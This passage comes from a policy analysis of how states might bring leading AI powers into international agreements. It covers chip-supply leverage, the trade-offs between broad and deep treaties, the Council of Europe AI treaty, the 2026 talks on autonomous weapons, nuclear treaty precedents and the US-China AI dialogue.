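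TSMC also depends on its customers based in North America, which provided about three-quarters of its revenue in 2025. Nvidia designs the AI chips that TSMC makes for it, so TSMC cannot simply sell them to someone else. A Taiwanese embargo would therefore ruin Taiwan's most important company before it stopped American AI development.

Security guarantees give the United States still more power over these countries. It stations troops in Japan and South Korea, which are both close to nuclear-armed North Korea, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. Taiwan depends on American weapons and on the possibility that American forces would help it resist a Chinese invasion. The MIRI draft suggests that Taiwan, which is not a UN member, could accept inspections without becoming a party, as it does for nuclear material. But the United States is a party to that nuclear arrangement, so it is not evidence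 of what Taiwan could do against American wishes.

Washington has already used this kind of power in trade. To secure lower tariffs in 2025, Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, and South Korea promised $350 billion. Foreign users also depend on American cloud companies, which had about 70 percent of the European market in 2025, and on American models, which Washington cut off in June 2026. Countries that impose an embargo on chips could lose the services their own hospitals, banks and ministries rely on.

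The Netherlands is in the best position of the four. It is under less military pressure than the Asian suppliers, and a 2023 law allows the EU to answer economic coercion with tariffs and restrictions on services. But the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy reduces its bargaining power. So far the pressure has come from the United States, at whose urging the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019 and later added restrictions on older models.

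### Supply chain promises to the United States

Three of the four suppliers have also joined Pax Silica. Japan and South Korea were founding signatories. The Elcano Royal Institute lists the Netherlands as a member and Taiwan as a guest, though neither is among the seven launch signatories in ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). In June, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the Commission had signed on behalf of the whole EU. The *Pax Silica Declaration* calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security".

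A separate AI Opportunity Statement had 35 signatories by August. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Signatories would find it awkward to punish the United States for refusing strict regulation.

The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 is more specific about what its signatories want to protect. According to the text in Tulsa Today, the "sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials, knowledge and means of production that are essential to AI supply chains and that a hostile actor could use to gain a military or intelligence advantage or "undue economic leverage over the participants". The signatories also stress coordination against economic coercion and supply chain disruption. Ten countries signed on 15 November, including Japan and South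 Korea but not the Netherlands or Taiwan.

If South Korea then refused to sell memory to American companies until Washington joined a treaty, American officials could fairly call this coercion and disruption. The declaration is not binding, so it would not make the refusal illegal, and none of its five proposed working groups deals with enforcing access to supplies. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that participants discussed what the groups might deliver over the next six months. The groups' work could make withdrawal more expensive if it leads to shared projects and investments. For now, the declaration mainly shows which side these governments expect to be on in a dispute over supplies.

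It is therefore very unlikely that any of the four would cut off the United States over an AI treaty. They could do it serious harm, but they would suffer at least as much themselves, and three of them would be risking their defence against a nuclear-armed neighbour. A severe AI disaster might make them more willing to act. They might also be more willing if an American government withdrew its security guarantees for other reasons, because they would then have less to lose.

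### When China is the state outside

The United States would help impose an embargo on China, so the American parts in ASML's and TSMC's products would strengthen the embargo, and no participant would have to risk American protection. The San Francisco Declaration suits such an embargo well. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) notes that the declaration does not name China. Its language about theft, illicit transfer and hostile actors still describes what American officials accuse China of doing.

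China already faces most of the penalty that other states could impose for staying out. It cannot buy EUV machines, and American rules restrict its access to the best AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and much chipmaking equipment. Governments imposed these limits because they feared China's armed forces, and they would probably keep them if China joined an AI treaty. If so, the limits give China no reason to join.

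Suppliers could solve this by offering relief. The MIRI draft offers some, since a party could normally expect approval to buy AI chips, which would remain under monitoring. Its rules on chipmaking equipment are stricter, because a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. Any transfer would need the consent of the whole council, so the United States could block it. Monitored chips might still attract China, because Huawei's output is so far below Nvidia's that legal access to foreign chips would be very valuable to Chinese developers. But China would have to trust that the supply would continue after years of being cut off, and the United States would have to sell chips to its main rival.

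The suppliers could instead tighten the restrictions by ending service on the older lithography machines China already has, or by stopping Chinese companies from renting chips in foreign data centres. This would hurt ASML, which made about a third of its sales in China in 2025. It would also invite retaliation from China, which refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets.

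In September 2025, for example, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and within weeks European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. The chips were cheap and technically simple, but carmakers could not quickly replace them.

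### How much pressure would be enough?

Optimists can point to the concessions China won from the United States by restricting exports of rare earths. After Washington raised tariffs in April 2025, China began requiring licences to export several rare earths, and some car factories in the United States and Europe soon ran short of magnets. Later that year the two governments agreed to a truce, in which China suspended a further set of controls and the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a new export rule for a year. An alliance that controlled EUV machines, advanced chip fabrication and memory would hold inputs that are even harder to replace.

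They can also argue that a penalty need not be large. In Nordhaus's model, a tariff of a few percent was enough when the carbon price was modest. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under the threat of losing perhaps 1 percent of its chemical exports. If an AI treaty required only independent testing and incident reports, which most leading developers already accept in Europe, a small commercial loss might persuade those developers to press their government to join.

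Sceptics have good reason to discount the rare-earth example. China does not rely on American troops, and it wanted Washington to reverse recent measures, which is a much smaller request than joining a permanent treaty with inspections. The treaty precedents were also easier cases than AI. By 1997 the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons. In 2026 its president told the UN that whoever wins superintelligence wins overall. A government that believes this would accept a very large loss of trade rather than slow down, and so would a rival that thought it could catch up. On a smaller scale, countries in Nordhaus's results at $100 a ton pay the tariff because compliance costs more.

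The demands of a treaty therefore matter as much as the strength of the penalty. The sceptics are right that penalties would not bring the United States into a treaty that caps or pauses frontier training, because Washington would expect to lose a great deal by joining and the countries best placed to punish it most need its protection. Penalties might work for a treaty on testing and reporting. Members could give companies from participating states faster approval or preference in public contracts, which would cost members much less than an embargo and give Washington less to retaliate against. American companies would then lose some business every year that their government stayed out. It is uncertain whether they would lobby for a treaty as hard as the chemical industry did, because an administration that opposes global governance could instead threaten tariffs on any country that gave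 others preference.

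## Is a weaker agreement with the leading state better than a stronger one without it?

If pressure cannot bring a leading state into an agreement, the other governments can weaken the text until that state accepts it, go ahead without that state, or add a narrower arrangement that it will join. The best choice depends on how much each option would change what states and developers do, compared with what they would have done anyway.

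### Breadth against depth

Suppose developers carry out 100 large training runs a year, 70 of them in the leading state, and already give outside testers two weeks with each new model. The other states want to require ten weeks, but the leading state would accept no more than four.

| Agreement | Weeks of testing the text requires | Weeks it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks for everyone | 400 | 200 |
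| Ten weeks, without the leading state | 300 | 240 |
| Ten weeks for the others, four for the leading state | 580 | 380 |

The four-week rule requires more testing than the strict rule but adds less, because half of the testing it requires would have happened anyway. The leading state would have to accept a 4.4-week rule for a common rule to add as much testing as the strict rule does without that state.

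The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined the depth of cooperation as this difference between what a treaty requires and what states would do without it. Their 1996 article, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, replied to scholars who had noticed that states obey most treaties without any threat of punishment. Downs and his co-authors suspected that states comply because most treaties require little. The deeper an agreement is, the more a state can gain by cheating while others comply, so the penalty for cheating has to be larger. A good record of compliance with shallow treaties therefore doesn't show that a deep one would hold without enforcement.

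*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, a second 1998 article by the same three authors, considers how an agreement should grow. If all potential members write the rules together, the reluctant ones weaken them. A small group of committed states can instead set strict rules first and admit others as they become willing to accept something close to them. The European Union grew from six members to 27 roughly in this way, and each newcomer had to adopt the existing body of law.

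The newcomers to the EU wanted access to a large market, though, and most were small compared with the existing members. The United States would be the largest member of any AI agreement it joined, and could ask for changes as a condition of joining. A group that plans to grow therefore needs a rule that new members accept the existing text.

In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Michael Gilligan showed that the trade-off comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. If members can make different levels of commitment, a reluctant state can join at a low level without the others having to do less (the last row of the table). The Montreal Protocol worked partly this way, giving developing countries ten more years to begin cutting ozone-depleting chemicals.

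Gilligan's solution is less useful when one state's lower level makes the others' higher level more expensive. If a French developer has to wait ten weeks before a release and an American one waits four, customers may move to the American developer. The solution doesn't help at all with an agreement to pause training, because a leading state that paused less than the others would keep developing.

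### How the Council of Europe left companies to each party

The Council of Europe's AI treaty is the clearest case of governments weakening a text on AI to keep the United States involved. The Council's 46 member states negotiated it with the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. An early draft covered both public bodies and private companies. Luca Bertuzzi reported for Euractiv in January 2024 that the United States wanted the treaty to cover companies only in countries that opted in, and that Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan supported a narrower scope. The European Commission wanted companies covered from the start. Governments drafted the treaty in closed sessions, so press reports and leaked documents are the main evidence of who asked for what.

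Article 3 of the final text is a compromise. Every party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It announces its choice in a declaration, which it may change at any time. A government could probably comply by pointing to its existing laws on consumer protection and discrimination.

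By October 2026, the states that had asked for the concession had signed the treaty, but none had ratified it. The United States, Britain and Israel signed in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The weaker wording remains in the treaty, although the administration that negotiated the American terms has left office and its successor has shown no sign of sending the treaty to the Senate.

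Even so, the wording did less harm than a common low standard would have. Much as Gilligan described, a party can do the minimum for companies without lowering the EU's commitments. The treaty did lose the chance to hold every party to the stricter option. But without that choice, it might have had few members outside Europe, and it would have added little to what EU law already requires of companies.

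### Five days in Geneva

In November 2026, states disagreed over whether to start negotiations on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) covers the conference where 128 states debated these weapons, a five-yearly review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1980 convention is a framework with five protocols, each setting rules for one kind of weapon, and its members decide by consensus. Anews notes in a separate explainer that some autonomous weapons use no AI, so the conference is better evidence about how a reluctant power can influence a text than about rules for frontier models.

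In 2023 the members had told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The next question was whether to turn those elements into a treaty.

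Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that a new group negotiate a protocol over 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft that year. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, reports that their proposal named no specific prohibitions and would have built on the experts' elements. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028.

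On 29 October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution that urged the convention's members to "advance to negotiations". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

The American government made a counter-proposal in a working paper of 4 November: five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). It argued that governments could adopt non-binding rules faster and update them as technology changed. Such rules would also avoid creating separate legal regimes that applied only to countries that had ratified a treaty. The government added that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians, and that nobody had established that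 autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate.

This position is older than the Trump administration's campaign against global governance of AI. Under President Biden, the United States rejected a binding agreement and proposed a voluntary code of conduct, according to SpaceWar's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). Breaking Defense (2023) described a fear in Washington that a treaty would hobble the countries that complied with it.

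The objection to separate regimes applies to almost any treaty, since treaties bind only the states that accept them. The weapons convention already allows separate regimes, because a state must accept at least two protocols when it joins but can decline the rest. A non-binding text avoids dividing states into two legal groups only because it binds none of them. The stronger version of the objection is that a government that expects a rival such as Russia to stay outside a ban can reasonably worry about fighting under rules its rival does not accept, and that allied armies find it awkward to operate together under different rules.

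Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day by demanding that observers speak only at the end, IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports. No other state supported the demand. Much of the bargaining that followed took place behind closed doors. The most detailed account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty.

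| When | What the draft mandate proposed |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Several versions, ending with an instrument that has binding and non-binding elements |
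| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the final text contains neither. The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. In 2028 they are due to recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

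Reports disagree about where some other governments stood. IBTimes UK, relying on the American broadcaster NPR, lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, lists both as opponents of new binding law. The same summary says that China was open to a new protocol, and that diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but thought the Americans had looked for a compromise. Løvold's headline blames both Russia and the United States. The American delegation may have done less on the last night than the headline implies, but the result was much closer to what Washington had asked for than to the seven states' proposal.

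Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The outcome is a small step forward from the 2023 mandate, because the members have moved from elements of an instrument to the instrument itself. But the majority gave up its main demands in one night, while Russia and the United States promised only to attend more meetings, and either can block a protocol in 2028. The Council of Europe's concession at least produced a finished treaty that others could use.

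### Taking the text somewhere else

A majority blocked by a veto can move to a forum that decides by vote. Before the previous review conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) described a choice between negotiating a protocol and leaving the convention to start talks elsewhere. In a joint statement before the 2026 meeting, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus. Stop Killer Robots has identified the General Assembly as a possible alternative.

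Governments have several times moved negotiations out of forums that require consensus. After talks on cluster munitions stalled in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, Norway began a separate process in 2007, and supporters completed a ban the following year. The United States, Russia and China have not joined it. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China abstained, then joined in 2020. Its decision is some evidence that a large outsider may join later, although the United States signed the arms trade treaty and never ratified it, and Russia never signed.

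Another argument for moving the talks to the General Assembly is that it includes countries outside the weapons convention. Future of Life Institute (2024), a campaign group, counted 66 such UN members, all of which could negotiate and vote in the Assembly.

Supporters of the existing forum can answer that the countries with the most advanced weapons take part in it. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States praised the expert group for bringing together people with military, technical, legal and policy experience. This participation helps when experts are working out what a rule should mean, but it helps less when they cannot turn the result into a rule. Even if they could, a state in the weapons convention would be free to reject the new protocol.

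The vote of 163 states also overstates how many would follow a treaty process out of the convention, because the resolution asked for talks inside the convention and did not require a binding result. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 governments that spoke in favour of a treaty during the conference. That number is probably a better guide, though it includes states that may prefer a treaty only if their rivals join.

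### A treaty that waits for everyone

Some negotiators have written a treaty that cannot take effect without the states that matter most. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, but under Article XIV it enters into force only after 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. These were the states that had taken part in the final stage of the talks and had nuclear power or research reactors.

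Britain, China and Russia insisted that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enter into force only after ratification by a list of states that included India, Pakistan and Israel, which had nuclear programmes outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India objected to the text, partly because this requirement put pressure on it to join, and blocked consensus at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Australia then took the treaty to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. This got around India's veto over the text, but India and 43 other states could still prevent the treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it.

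Thirty years after it opened for signature, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force, although more than 170 states have ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. All nine must ratify before the treaty can take effect, so any one of them can block it.

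The signatories have still benefited a good deal from the treaty. They pay for a network of more than 300 planned stations that detect explosions through seismic waves, sound and traces of radioactive material. Most of the stations already operate, and the network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. No other country openly tested a nuclear weapon between 1998 and 2025. It is hard to tell how much the treaty contributed to this, because the United States had already stopped testing in 1992 and could maintain its weapons with computer simulation. The signatories cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing again, and no treaty in force prohibited underground tests by the United States.

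A clause of this kind makes sense if the agreement would be dangerous or pointless for some members unless particular rivals joined. An agreement between the United States and China to pause frontier training would need one, since neither would want to stop while the other carried on. Such a clause makes much less sense for agreements on incident reports or safety tests, which are useful with any number of members.

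Negotiators can also soften a clause that requires certain states to ratify before a treaty takes effect. The 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America required every state in the region to ratify first, but allowed each government to waive that condition for itself. Mexico and others did so, and the treaty began to bind them within a couple of years. Brazil and Chile ratified without the waiver and were not bound until 1994. A frontier AI treaty could include the same option, so that cautious states could wait for the United States and China without delaying the rest.

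### The supplier that joined the club but not the treaty

A leading supplier that rejects a treaty may still accept a smaller arrangement covering part of the same subject. France was an important exporter of nuclear technology, but it refused to join the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and stayed out until 1992. It therefore had no place on the committee of treaty members that interpreted the export rules.

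In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year France, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada, West Germany and Japan, all nuclear suppliers, began meeting in London. Their meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the group published guidelines that required buyers of sensitive items to promise peaceful use, accept international inspection of what they bought and protect it from theft. Suppliers also agreed to restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the two routes to material for a bomb. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own export law.

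France announced in 1976 that it would stop exporting plants that separate plutonium, and two years later it abandoned a contract to build one in Pakistan. The United States was putting heavy pressure on France at the same time, so the group was not the only cause of these changes. France also resisted a stricter rule under which a buyer would have to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors. The suppliers adopted that rule only in 1992, the year France joined the treaty.

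The Nuclear Suppliers Group worked because none of the suppliers wanted to lose a sale to another or wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. France could accept limits on exports without accepting the Non-Proliferation Treaty's distinction between states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. But an informal group can change its rules under pressure from its strongest member. In 2008, the group exempted India from its inspection rule at the urging of the United States, although India was still outside the treaty.

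A suppliers' group for frontier AI could agree on when to withhold models with dangerous cyber or biological capabilities. It would need both China and the United States as members, or buyers could turn to the supplier outside the group, as drone customers did. Open weights would still be a problem, because a developer cannot take back a published model the way France pulled out of the Pakistani contract.

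### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun a narrower, bilateral arrangement. After Trump met Xi Jinping at the White House in September 2026, the Trump administration published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue between the two countries on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what the two governments would tell each other.

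Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave more detail on the plans before the next meeting. In prepared remarks in New York, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He also mentioned keeping human judgment in command of the technology.

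Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, while diplomats in Geneva were arguing over autonomous weapons. The next day Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

| Subject | Published by a government | Known only from remarks or not known |
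|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks | A White House fact sheet announces it | Bessent expected the two sides to share testing methods |
| Incident channel | The same fact sheet announces it | Which incidents count and what each side must report |
| Human control of military decisions | No written statement contains it | Bessent's account of what the leaders agreed |

Bessent's wording varied in ways that change the rule. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. If a general orders an attack and the drones then choose their own targets, the attack satisfies the third version but probably breaks the first.

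The Chinese account is vaguer still. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, 2026). This records only what Xi proposed, and it does not mention the armed forces. In November 2024, by contrast, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that statement. The newer understanding covers far more military decisions, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

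Its greatest value may be in a crisis between the two countries, when each would want to know that a person had approved an attack. It gives other states nothing to enforce, and it may make a wider agreement harder to reach. According to Antena 3, the United States told other governments in Geneva that the two presidents had discussed human control that week, but still hesitated to accept a binding treaty. That one remark is weak evidence that Washington sees the bilateral talks as a substitute for a treaty. The talks and a treaty could also support each other, since China was reportedly open to a protocol and both governments say they want people in charge.

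### Which choice suits which obligation?

| Obligation | Best choice | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A common way to report incidents | Weaken the text to include the leading state | It actually sends reports |
| Testing before sale | Go ahead without it | The members' markets are worth the cost of the tests |
| Limits on transferring dangerous models | A separate suppliers' arrangement | China and the United States both take part |
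| A pause or cap on frontier training | A treaty that starts only when both have joined | Each can check on the other |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Go ahead without it, and welcome a bilateral arrangement too | Members can accept some rivals staying outside |

For incident reporting, a weaker agreement that includes the leading state is better, because most of the missing reports would come from that state. A loose duty that brings in half of them is more useful than a strict one that brings in none. For testing, a stronger agreement without the leading state is better. Its developers already want to sell to the members, so the members can demand more of them than the leading state's government would accept. The members would give up that advantage if they agreed to a low common standard to win its signature.

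The case for going ahead without a leading state is weakest where members fear that state. Members could leave a ban on autonomous weapons, as several of Russia's neighbours left the Mine Ban Convention when war seemed more likely. Countries far from any such rival could still keep the rules, and a ban would give them a common position on what their armies may buy.

A pause is the only obligation for which having no treaty may be better than having one without the leading state. If other states stopped and American developers carried on, the members would lose whatever influence their own developers had, and the most dangerous work would continue. The exception is a group of states that want to stop for their own safety and have little frontier development to lose.

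Governments that weaken a text should get something definite in return. The Council of Europe's members gave the United States its flexible clause before they knew whether it would ratify, and the majority in Geneva accepted weaker wording without any promise about 2028. Negotiators could instead put a time limit on a concession. If the AI treaty had reserved its option on private companies for states that ratified within two years of signing, the option would have expired for the United States in September 2026. Any state joining after that would have had to apply the treaty to companies in full.
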